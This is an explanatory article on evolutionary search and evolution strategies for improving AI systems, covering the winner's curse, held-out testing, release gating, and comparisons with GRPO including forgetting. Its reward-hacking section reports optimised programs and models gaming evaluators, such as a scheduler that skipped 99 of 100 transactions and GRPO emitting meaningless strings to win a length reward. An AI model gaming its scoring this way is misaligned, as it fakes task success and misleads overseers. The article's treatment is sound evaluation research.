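# Evolutionary search for improving AI systems, and how its results are validated before deployment

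## How evolutionary search works and what it means to accept a result

Evolutionary search improves something by producing variants of it, scoring them, and making further variants from those that scored well. In artificial intelligence, it can be used to improve the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), a prompt, a computer program, or an agent (a language model together with the code that lets it act). The method requires a way to score variants and enough computing power to score many of them, but not a theory of why one variant works better than another.

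A candidate is one variant under evaluation, and a search's population is the set of candidates it evaluates or keeps at one time. Fitness is the score that the search tries to raise. The evaluator is the program, model or person that produces the score. The incumbent is the version in use, which a candidate has to beat to replace it.

### Variation, scoring and selection

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran a loop small enough to follow by hand. A language model sorts questions into types, following a one-sentence instruction that serves as the first incumbent. In the variation step, the model reads that instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new instructions. Each new instruction is tested on the same small set of questions (16 in the smallest version), and its fitness is the share the model answers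 correctly. The best of the four replaces the incumbent if its fitness is higher. Each round is called a generation, and a run lasts about 20 generations.

Many searches keep more than one survivor. A textbook genetic algorithm might start with 100 random sets of weights for a neural network, keep the 20 that do best at the task, and fill the other 80 places with offspring. It makes the offspring by mixing the weights of two survivors (crossover) and changing a few weights at random (mutation).

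The same loop works on very different material. Evolution strategies (ES) add random noise to a model's weights many times and move the weights towards the noise that scored well. Other searches evolve training settings, such as the learning rate or the loss function, which is the formula that measures a model's error during training. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the examples of FunSearch, which evolves executable code, and EvoPrompt, which applies mutation and crossover to prompts. With agents, the search usually leaves the language model unchanged and evolves its harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it.

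Adding random noise is a good way to vary a network's weights, because a slightly altered network usually behaves slightly differently. But randomly changing characters in code almost always breaks the program, so recent systems have a language model propose the variations. The model reads a parent, often with its score and a record of its failures, and writes a changed version that has a fair chance of running. GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, works like this. Most proposals are still bad, so progress depends mainly on selection. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a crude instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, and stronger proposers changed those figures little.

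Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel published the founding work on evolution strategies, a method for numerical optimisation, in the 1970s. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) brought the method to deep learning at OpenAI in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, using 1,440 parallel workers to train a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. For some years afterwards, such work used networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) then applied the method to all the weights of language models with billions of parameters in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*.

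Reinforcement learning is easy to confuse with evolutionary search because it also tries things and reinforces what scores well. A standard form for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One model answers the same question several times (64 in that paper), and a reward model scores the answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the first gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Training then uses gradients, which give the direction to move each weight, to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. To keep the model near a reference copy, training also penalizes KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the copy's.

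In GRPO the variants are answers from a single set of weights, while in evolution strategies they are whole models. Salimans and colleagues describe this as the difference between noise in actions and noise in parameters. They show that over a long task, the variance of a simple action-noise estimate (the square of its typical error) grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps, while the corresponding term for parameter noise does not depend on the number of steps. Outside weight training, it matters more that evolutionary search never needs a gradient, so it can work on a prompt or a Python file, for which no gradient exists.

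### Parent, incumbent, deployed version

"Selecting" a candidate can mean three different decisions. A search may keep it as a parent for later variants. The people running the search may adopt it as the new incumbent, either directly or through a rule they wrote. An organisation may deploy it to users. A poor parent wastes some computation, a poor incumbent distorts every later comparison, and a poor deployment affects people who had no part in the experiment. A single acceptance criterion, meaning a condition fixed in advance that a candidate must meet, is therefore unlikely to suit all three decisions.

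The current score can be a bad guide for choosing parents. *SkillNEO* (Ma, Miao and colleagues, 2026) evolved agent skills, which are bundles of written instructions and scripts that an agent consults during a task. Repairing a bundle can take several edits. If one edit corrects how the agent reads its input but the output step is still broken, the score may stay the same or even fall. The search therefore normally takes parents from the newest generation without requiring them to beat their own parents, and it saves the best version so far separately. In the recorded runs, some low-scoring versions were ancestors of the version the search finally chose.

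*Organon* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a search gave candidates with a score of zero a small chance of becoming parents because they "held the real designs". Keeping such candidates can help preserve variety. The chapter *Open-ended Neuroevolution* in the textbook *Neuroevolution*, by Miikkulainen, Risi and colleagues, explains that strong selection quickly finds good solutions in the most promising region but loses the variety that produces unexpected ones. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that existing selection rules for coding agents may consider novelty, ancestry or cost as well as task results.

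A parent's value lies in the quality of its offspring. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) measures this directly. The experimenters generated three separate children from each of 16 parents by the same process, then ran every parent and child through the test tasks eight times. During a search, this quality can only be estimated from the few children produced so far. Such an estimate went wrong in *Organon*, where a rule that credited candidates with their best child's score ranked a candidate rated 1.13× above one rated 2.85×, and produced the two worst results of its batch.

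Adoption depends on a narrower question, whether the candidate is better than the incumbent now. The score is the right evidence for this, but it is noisy. Ma and colleagues run each new bundle once, then give the three most promising two more runs each. They also rerun the incumbent three times so that it doesn't keep its place because of an old lucky score. (They call this step "deployment", though it takes place entirely inside the experiment.) Even many runs may not show which is better. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines a pool of 100 candidate skills, each with 16 runs on each of 10 tasks. The pool contained real improvements, but on the paper's evidence, neither test runs nor language models acting as judges could reliably distinguish helpful candidates from harmful ones.

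A deployed system meets conditions that the search did not score. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan replaced GPT-5.4 in its food-delivery customer service with a smaller model of its own. Each update trained a single model on its own confirmed failures, so this was not evolutionary search, but the same release checks could be used for a candidate from any source. The candidate first runs through a fixed set of simulated conversations. Its combined score, based on outcomes and inspection of the transcripts, must be at least as high as that of the version already deployed. The company then compares the candidate with the incumbent, GPT-5.4, on live traffic. Finally, a person approves the release.

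A gate on outcomes alone would have missed problems in their first model, which completed substantially more simulated cases than the untuned base model but had more confirmed failures in its conversations than either the base model or GPT-5.4. Over the next five updates, the share of simulated cases it passed rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, while the rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. Jiang and colleagues' goal for replacement also has three parts: quality may fall short of the incumbent's by no more than a set tolerance, hard violations such as prohibited actions may not increase, and the cost must be lower. A model that does the job better than the incumbent can therefore still fail if it commits more hard violations.

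Open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new and varied candidates with no fixed end point, makes this last decision harder. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that at any point in such a search, later outputs will be less predictable to an observer than those produced so far, so nobody can assess their safety in advance. The argument is somewhat weaker when reviewers examine each finished candidate before approving it, because they can test the candidate directly. But their tests reflect what someone expected candidates to do, and a search that rewards novelty keeps producing candidates that depart further from those expectations. If the search continues inside the deployed product, reviewers have no finished candidate to approve.

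### Why the best score misleads

Suppose a search produces 100 candidates, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests each on 40 independent items. The standard error of a single score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 40, or about 7.9 percentage points, so most candidates will score between 42 and 58%. But the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, which here is 50 + 2.5 × 7.9, or about 70%. The winner therefore appears about 20 points more accurate than it is, even though it is no better than the other candidates.

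Testing more candidates makes this worse. With 1,000 candidates, the expected best score is about 75%. Testing each candidate on more items helps, but slowly, because the error in a score shrinks only with the square root of the number of items. With 100 candidates, it takes 160 items per candidate to bring the expected best score down to about 60%.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. Hu and Tang give its size as (1 − h²) × σ × κ, assuming normally distributed errors and fresh items. σ is the spread of the measured scores among the candidates, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, about 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between candidates. In the example above, h² is zero and the formula gives the same 20 points. When candidates truly differ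 a great deal, h² is close to one and the top score is only slightly inflated.

The example is also mild in one respect, because none of its candidates is worse than the starting system. Suppose an edit lowers the true score by 8 points, and the comparison with the incumbent has a standard error of 8 points. The edit will still score higher than the incumbent about one time in six. In those cases the measurement overstates the edit by about 12 points on average, so the log records an average gain of about 4 points for a change that lost 8. Adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is called false acceptance.

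The distortion in real loops is about this large. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs, the final score on the items used for selection exceeded accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. With 16 selection items, GEPA's measured improvement on question sorting was 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2. On a set of banking queries, the measured improvement was 18.8 points and the real one was 1.2, which is within the margin of error of zero.

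The usual remedy is to divide the examples into a development set, which the search uses to choose between candidates, and a test set, which is held back until the choice is final. The winner that scored 70% in the search will on average score 50% on these fresh items, because that is its true success rate. The test set has to be large, since another 40 items would carry the same 7.9-point error, while 1,000 items reduce it to 1.6. A test set of that size is practical because only the winner is run on it. Scoring 100 candidates on 40 items takes 4,000 runs, and the final test adds 1,000. Even a small test set removes the systematic part of the error. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused items, with a tenth of the resources used by the search, removed the average bias in the reported gain, though any single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

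A test set protects against lucky scores only while it stays separate from the search. If a team looks at the test result and returns to the search to improve it, the test set becomes a development set, and lucky scores can accumulate through repeated reuse. Some studies have no separate test. Ma and colleagues report that their skills raised a small model's average reward from 49.1% to 66.4%, but they measured this on the same 86 tasks for which the search had developed the skills. Luck is probably not the main explanation, because the skills also improved a stronger model that was not used in the search, by 10.5 points on the 41 tasks whose skills had changed. Neither result shows how well the skills would work on new tasks.

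### Reward hacking

A candidate can also win by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. This is called reward hacking, and it means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Unlike noise, this problem does not go away with more data.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found a clear case at IBM while comparing three search strategies in *Evolution or Illusion?*. One task was to order 100 database transactions to finish the whole batch as early as possible. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + finishing time). A validity check confirmed that the program's output was a proper ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all 100. The top program scheduled only one transaction in each batch and ignored the other 99. It scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all 100 scored 4,386.

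Fresh batches would not expose this program, because it would skip 99 transactions in each of them too. It would still lead on a test set that used the same evaluator. Re-scoring on new items therefore catches a candidate that scored well by luck, but not one that exploits a flaw in the evaluator. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a training reward is not an independent verifier. A gain may come from exploiting the reward when the candidate and its scorer share data or when training optimises them together. The scheduler needed a different check that counts the transactions.

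Longer searches are more likely to find such gaps. Only two of the 40 independent runs of that strategy produced the one-transaction trick, so it would have had about a one-in-seven chance of appearing in a study with three runs, a common number in this field. The second strategy found a milder version, a program that dropped about 45 transactions from one batch and completed the other two. It scored 4,973, only 13% more than the best complete schedule, so it looked like an ordinary improvement.

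## Fine-tuning language models with evolution strategies

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a particular task or style of answer. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning (RL), using methods such as GRPO. At the ICML conference in 2026, Qiu and colleagues presented evolution strategies as an alternative. They report higher accuracy than RL on an arithmetic puzzle, more consistent results between runs, and less reward hacking. Other groups have since reproduced only some of these results.

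### The algorithm

The search starts from the pretrained weights, θ, and repeats four steps.

1. Draw N sets of random noise, ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Each set has one number for every weight in the model, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Build candidate n by adding σ × εₙ to the weights, where σ is a small constant, and measure its average reward Rₙ on the training questions.
3. Standardise the rewards: Zₙ = (Rₙ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
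4. Move the weights: θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ, where α is the learning rate.

The textbook rule also divides by σ, but Qiu and colleagues fold this division into α. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), a later comparison with GRPO, uses the same simplified rule.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ = 1.00, with noise scale σ = 0.1, learning rate α = 0.05 and N = 4 candidates. The sampled noise values are 1.2, 0.3, −0.4 and −1.1, so the candidates have weights of 1.12, 1.03, 0.96 and 0.89. They answer 7, 5, 5 and 3 of ten questions correctly. If the reward is the fraction correct, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so the standardised rewards are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Multiplying each by its noise gives 1.70, 0, 0 and 1.56, which average 0.81. The new weight is 1.00 + 0.05 × 0.81, or about 1.04. The worst candidate raises the weight almost as much as the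 best one does, because its low score came from a lower weight.

In a real model, the same few Z values multiply the noise on billions of weights. If a weight has no effect on the reward, its noise is unrelated to the Z values, so its expected change is zero. But the weight still changes in each iteration and therefore drifts at random (the next section covers the consequences).

Each update discards all the candidates and replaces the old weights with new ones without comparing the two, even if the model has become worse. Any checking has to happen afterwards, when someone decides which saved version of the model to use.

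Most of the engineering work by Qiu and colleagues goes into saving memory. The noise for one candidate is as large as the model itself, about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at two bytes each, so storing it for 30 candidates would take 420 gigabytes. But a random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed, so the program stores only one seed per candidate. It adds the noise to the model's own weights one layer at a time, scores the result, then regenerates the noise from the seed and subtracts it. This takes only enough extra memory for one layer. Machines working in parallel need to exchange only seeds and rewards. As a shortcut, the program restarts the generator at every layer. Unlike in the textbook method, the noise in different layers is therefore partly correlated, but this made no significant difference in preliminary experiments.

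The candidates answer by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. A language model normally picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two candidates could score differently by chance. With greedy decoding, every difference in score comes from the weights. A candidate may still score well by luck if it happens to suit the 200 questions in the training set.

### A cloud of models

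Rewards such as "correct or not" change in jumps as the weights change, so they have no useful gradient. Suppose the one-weight model earns 1 if its weight is above 1.05 and 0 otherwise. At θ = 1.00 the reward's slope is zero, so it doesn't show which way to move θ. But if the weight is randomly perturbed with σ = 0.1, about 31% of the perturbed models earn 1, and moving θ to 1.04 raises this share to 46%.

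Evolution strategies optimise this average, F(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)], which is the expected reward of models sampled around θ. Its slope is E[R(θ + σε) × ε] / σ, and step 4 estimates the direction of that slope from N samples.

An excellent model adds little to this average if models with slightly different weights perform poorly. If only weights between 1.200 and 1.201 earned the reward, a cloud of samples centred on that range would average just 0.4% of it. The search therefore favours regions where most small changes to the weights do not lower the reward.

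### Accuracy on reasoning tasks

The main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for all seven models: N = 30, σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and 500 iterations on 200 problems. That comes to 3 million scored answers per model, and the RL runs stopped at the same number. The test set had 2,000 other problems.

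| Model | Accuracy before training (%) | Best of five RL baselines (%) | ES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

With 2,000 test problems, a lead of nine points is far outside the margin of error, while the lead of 0.9 points on the smallest model is within it. The baselines are a bigger concern, because on Qwen2.5-1.5B one implementation of GRPO reached 14.8% at best and another 27.8%, a larger gap than the one between ES and the best RL result. The paper calls its comparison conservative because ES was not tuned for each model while the RL methods were. But according to its appendix, that tuning covered four settings for the weaker implementations,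 and the stronger one ran at its defaults.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison at Berkeley in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, using Qiu and colleagues' ES code and the stronger GRPO implementation. They trained two small models on 200 examples from each of four tasks. The tasks included GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems).

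| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B: ES (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B: GRPO (%) | Llama-3.2-1B: ES (%) | Llama-3.2-1B: GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight cases. Abdi and colleagues describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, but the gap was 22 points for Llama on Countdown. Their ES score in that case is close to the 16.8% reported by Qiu and colleagues, but their GRPO score is two and a half times Qiu and colleagues' best RL result for the same model. At least for this model, the lead that Qiu and colleagues found for ES seems to reflect a weak RL baseline. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two papers report different results for both methods. Abdi and colleagues report 53.0% for ES, compared with 37.3% in the earlier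 paper. They use the best accuracy reached at any point in training, which inflates the scores for both methods somewhat, but probably not by 16 points. They suggest differences in GRPO implementation, settings or evaluation as possible causes.

Qiu and colleagues claim only that ES is competitive with RL on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems and compared it with three RL-trained models released by other groups. On MATH500, a 500-problem benchmark, the model scored 53.0% before training. Three saved versions of the ES model scored 76.6 to 80.6%, and the RL models scored 78.0 to 80.6%. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the best ES version scored about 48.3% and the best RL model 49.6%.

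These figures have the selection problem described in the previous section. The experimenters had no separate development set, so they picked the three versions partly by their scores on the benchmarks they then reported. They say this is standard practice, and the RL models may have had the same advantage. The choice of version can change the scores considerably. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the three versions scored 20.0%, 33.3% and 20.0%.

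Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that under fixed settings the training reward often rises, peaks and then falls, with both ES and GRPO, so taking the last version would not be a safe alternative. With ES, the reward falls less after the peak when the population is larger.

Qiu and colleagues also tested ES on two kinds of puzzle. On ARC-AGI, where the task is to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's score rose from 0.2% to 29.5% after training on 200 tasks. A 3-billion-weight model's score rose from 2.5% to 69.5% (66.5% in the paper's appendix) on Sudoku with 4 × 4 grids instead of the usual 9 × 9. These gains show that ES can teach a model a task it almost always fails. The paper reports no RL result for either puzzle, so it is unclear whether RL would have done better.

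### Many answers to one question

When a program can check answers, a model can try a problem many times. The relevant measure is then Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct, rather than Pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer. The two measures can rank models differently. A model that solves the same 60% of problems on every attempt scores 60% on both. A model with a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt has a Pass@1 of 30%, but its Pass@16 is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%.

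In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared ES and GRPO on both measures with matched computation. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks, including general knowledge and programming. They trained a fourth model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, on harder mathematics and evaluated it on four competition-style tests. The table gives averages over the tasks, in percent.

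| Model | Pass@1: base | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: base | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO scores higher than ES on single answers for every model, and ES scores higher at 32 answers, but most of the differences are small. On Qwen2.5-7B, ES made the model slightly worse at single answers, even on GSM8K itself (91.0%, down from 91.8% before training). The clearest pattern is that GRPO training on GSM8K left models below their untrained versions at both 16 and 32 answers in 15 of 18 comparisons.

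The usual explanation is that GRPO makes successful answers more probable until the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Ba and colleagues add that a varied population of models is more likely to find a correct answer than a uniform one with the same average success rate. If two models have a 10% and a 50% chance of solving a problem, one answer from each succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, while two answers from a model with the average chance of 30% succeed with probability 51%. ES produces a single model rather than a population, and their proof that the advantage carries over assumes that this model succeeds on each problem about as often as a reward-weighted mixture of the candidates.

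*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original ES paper, found a similar pattern in models of up to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, ES typically matched RL at two answers per question and beat it with more. On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned with ES gained 84 problems relative to the base model and lost 24, while a published RL model gained 52 and lost 106.

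Pass@K assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. Where no checker exists, a common substitute is to take the most frequent answer. Hayes and colleagues found that ES also overtook RL on this measure as the number of answers grew. Voting could not correct many of the RL model's failures, because in more than a quarter of the problems it had lost, it gave almost the same wrong answer every time.

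RL matches or beats ES on single answers in most of this study's comparisons, even though the study comes from the laboratory that proposed the method. Countdown in the original paper is the exception. On present evidence, ES is a reasonable choice when a system will sample many answers and check or vote on them, and GRPO is better when it will give only one.

### Does it resist reward hacking?

Qiu and colleagues base this claim on one experiment, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers. The reward was the negative of the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, and it did not depend on whether the model's answer was correct. The training set had two prompts, "Solve: 3 + 5 =" and a question about whether penguins can fly. The evaluation set had eight prompts, including one asking for the capital of France.

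Without a KL penalty, or with a very weak one, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. ES used no KL penalty and produced no such strings in twelve runs, four at each of three noise levels.

ES also achieved rewards similar to or better than GRPO's while changing the model's behaviour less. Rewards run from 0 to 1, where 1 means exactly the right length. Among the settings that averaged above 0.85, GRPO scored 0.867 to 0.911 with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.86 to 1.59, while the two ES settings scored 0.889 with a divergence of 0.27 and 0.919 with a divergence of 0.81. ES was also more consistent. The paper claims that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times higher, but that compares the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable ES setting, and other pairings give ratios as low as about five.

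Qiu and colleagues offer two reasons why ES may be less prone to reward hacking than GRPO. GRPO adds randomness at every token, so a long answer gives it many chances to produce a symbol that happens to earn a high reward, which training then reinforces. ES optimises the average reward of many models with slightly different parameters, and they argue that a hacked solution usually has no other good solutions around it.

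The second reason holds only for hacks that depend on precise weights. Many evaluator flaws are easy to exploit in slightly different ways. The transaction scheduler in the previous section scored well by leaving out work. If a reward had that flaw, every model in the cloud could exploit it, and the averaging would then not steer the search away from it.

The experiment is also too small to be conclusive, since twelve runs without a hack are compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. Neither reward nor KL divergence, the two measures used, shows whether the short answers were correct, so a model that replied "9" to 3 + 5 would have received full reward without looking like a hack. Qiu and colleagues use KL divergence as a stand-in for question-answering performance, with which they say it correlates strongly. Their impact statement suggests that models tuned with ES are less likely to lose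 their ethical guardrails, but the experiment did not test this. It does support the much narrower claim that ES avoided one particular failure of GRPO, on one task, without the penalty that GRPO needed.

### Why thirty perturbations can be enough

Earlier work with evolution strategies used populations of 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. By that standard, 30 perturbations should be far too few for a model with 7 billion weights. They give an update direction almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine of roughly √(30 / 7,000,000,000), or 0.00007. Classical theory therefore predicts that the number of evaluations must grow with the number of weights.

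Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied a version of ES that tests candidates in pairs, one made by adding noise to the model and the other by subtracting the same noise. If the reward is the number of correct answers in a small batch, the two candidates often tie, and a tied pair provides no information. They estimate the probability of a tie as 1 / √(4πB × p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)), where B is the number of questions, p is the model's accuracy, and ρ measures how far the two candidates get the same questions right. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 16 questions, p = 0.466 and ρ = 0.424, the formula gives 0.186, close to the measured rate of 0.190.

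At that rate, two pairs both tie less than 4% of the time. Across the 12 measured combinations of model and batch size, five pairs were always enough for a 95% chance that at least one would not tie. Ties therefore cannot explain a need for 30 candidates.

Cho and Han instead blame step 3, the standardisation, for the failure of very small populations. With two pairs, the standardised values are always equal and opposite, so a difference of one correct answer causes as large an update as a difference of ten. Their two-pair runs, on three models and two tasks, collapsed towards zero accuracy with standardisation. Without it, none collapsed and five of the six improved. Ba and colleagues found that standardisation helped, but their main runs used 32 perturbations, which give a far steadier estimate of the spread.

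This lowers the number of candidates that ES needs, but does not explain why a few random directions contain anything useful. Qiu and colleagues point to *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), which found that fine-tuning can work as well in a space of few dimensions as in the full space of weights.

Liang and colleagues develop this idea in terms of curvature, which is how sharply the reward bends as the weights move in a given direction. They propose that only a few directions have much curvature and that these account for most of the improvement. Random noise has a component along each of these directions, and its size does not depend on how many weights the model has. If a candidate improves whenever its noise in one particular direction exceeds one standard deviation, about 16% of candidates, or five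 in 30, will improve, whether the model has a thousand weights or 7 billion. On this account, the reward can rise and then fall because the high-curvature directions produce quick gains, and random drift in the many flat directions then slowly erodes those gains.

To test this, they perturbed Qwen models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, 240 times for each task and noise level, and calculated the average gain of the best candidate out of N. The gain levelled off at around 30 to 40 candidates, and larger models did not need more. The levelling off is weak evidence, because the best of N draws from almost any distribution grows slowly after the first few dozen, as the paper acknowledges. The lack of any shift with model size is stronger evidence. Part of the measured gain is also likely to be luck, since they used the same questions to pick the best candidate and to measure its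 gain. They also inferred the few steep directions from how the training behaves, without measuring the curvature directly.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) offer a different explanation, which is that good models are common near the pretrained weights. They define solution density as the probability that a random perturbation improves a task score by at least a given margin. In Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, density rose steadily with model size. Ba and colleagues' results are consistent with this trend. After 300 updates, the training reward was 0.035 lower with 16 perturbations than with 64 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but only 0.003 lower for one with 3 billion.

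If density is high enough, the update rule may hardly matter. Gan and Isola tested this with RandOpt, a method that has no update rule. It makes up to 5,000 random perturbations of the original model, keeps the 50 that score best on the training data, and answers each new question by a vote among those 50. With equal training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO (an older RL method), GRPO and ES. It brought a 7-billion-weight model to 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes on 200 processors. Much of RandOpt's performance comes from voting, since the single best perturbation did substantially worse. When PPO, GRPO and ES models also voted over 50 answers, they reached about 79% on Countdown. RandOpt failed on a small GPT-2 model and on networks without pretraining, as the density explanation predicts.

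Some of the gains from these perturbations are superficial. Gan and Isola sorted the gains of a 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K by cause. The original model had solved some problems but written the answers in a form the checker rejected, and correcting the format of these answers added 19.0 percentage points. Solving problems the original model had got wrong added 12.3. GRPO's gains also came partly from formatting. A search can therefore find improvements easily in part because the evaluator rewards something easy to change.

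The perturbations are also specialised. Gan and Isola scored 500 of them on seven tasks covering mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and those that helped most on one task tended to do worse on others. This specialisation was stronger in larger models. A search that scores candidates on a single task cannot detect when they get worse at others.

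## What evolution strategies change outside the trained task

Losing earlier abilities outside the trained task is a particular concern with evolution strategies (ES), because every update changes nearly every weight, including billions that have little to do with the task. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Four studies from 2026 measured it under ES, and they disagree about its cause and severity.

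### Measured losses

Abdi and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES) to fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown problems and tested saved versions on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Countdown accuracy had almost stopped rising after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best level. A model trained with GRPO on the same task kept its HellaSwag accuracy. Stopping ES at 200 iterations would have avoided part of the HellaSwag loss with almost no effect on Countdown accuracy, but a team that tracked only Countdown would have had no reason to stop there.

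Abdi and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the weights, using the square root of the sum of squared weight changes. After 500 iterations, the ES model was about 1,000 times farther from the original than the GRPO model. GRPO had left about 95% of the weights practically unchanged, while ES had changed most of them. They conclude that these large, widespread changes cause the forgetting. Their evidence is a correlation, since distance and forgetting both grew during training, as would anything else that builds up over a run. The comparison with GRPO is also uneven, because only the GRPO runs had a KL penalty. They tested forgetting with one model, one training task and one benchmark.

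*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* reports a broader test in which GRPO had no KL penalty. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each task had 200 training examples, and ES ran for 100 iterations per task. After each task, they tested the model on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions such as those on length and format.

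| Stage | MMLU: ES (%) | MMLU: GRPO (%) | IFEval: ES (%) | IFEval: GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| After Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| After mathematics | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| After chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| After BoolQ | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |
| Total change | −3.7 | +0.8 | +2.2 | −1.3 |

Of these changes, only ES's loss of knowledge is well supported. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of one score is about 0.35 points, and a drop of 3.7 points is far too large to be sampling noise. IFEval has 541 prompts and a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither method's change there is clearly different from zero. The results therefore don't establish that ES trades knowledge for instruction following, or that GRPO does the opposite.

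The experimenters also used KL divergence to measure how far each stage of training moved the model's answers on all four tasks. Qiu and colleagues had found that ES changed a model's outputs less than GRPO did, but they measured this on the task they were training. The first stage, which trained on Countdown, gave the same result on that task, with a KL divergence of 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO. On other tasks, ES changed the answers more. Training on mathematics moved the model's chemistry answers by 0.27 to 1.28 in the three ES runs, and by no more than 0.02 in the three GRPO runs.

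The ratio of average movement on the untrained tasks to movement on the trained task was 0.53 for ES, with a standard deviation of 0.41 between runs, and 0.23 for GRPO, with a standard deviation of 0.11. With only three runs per method and this much variation, the difference could be due to chance. In one GRPO run, training on chemistry also moved the BoolQ answers by 4.4, more than any single stage of ES moved any task.

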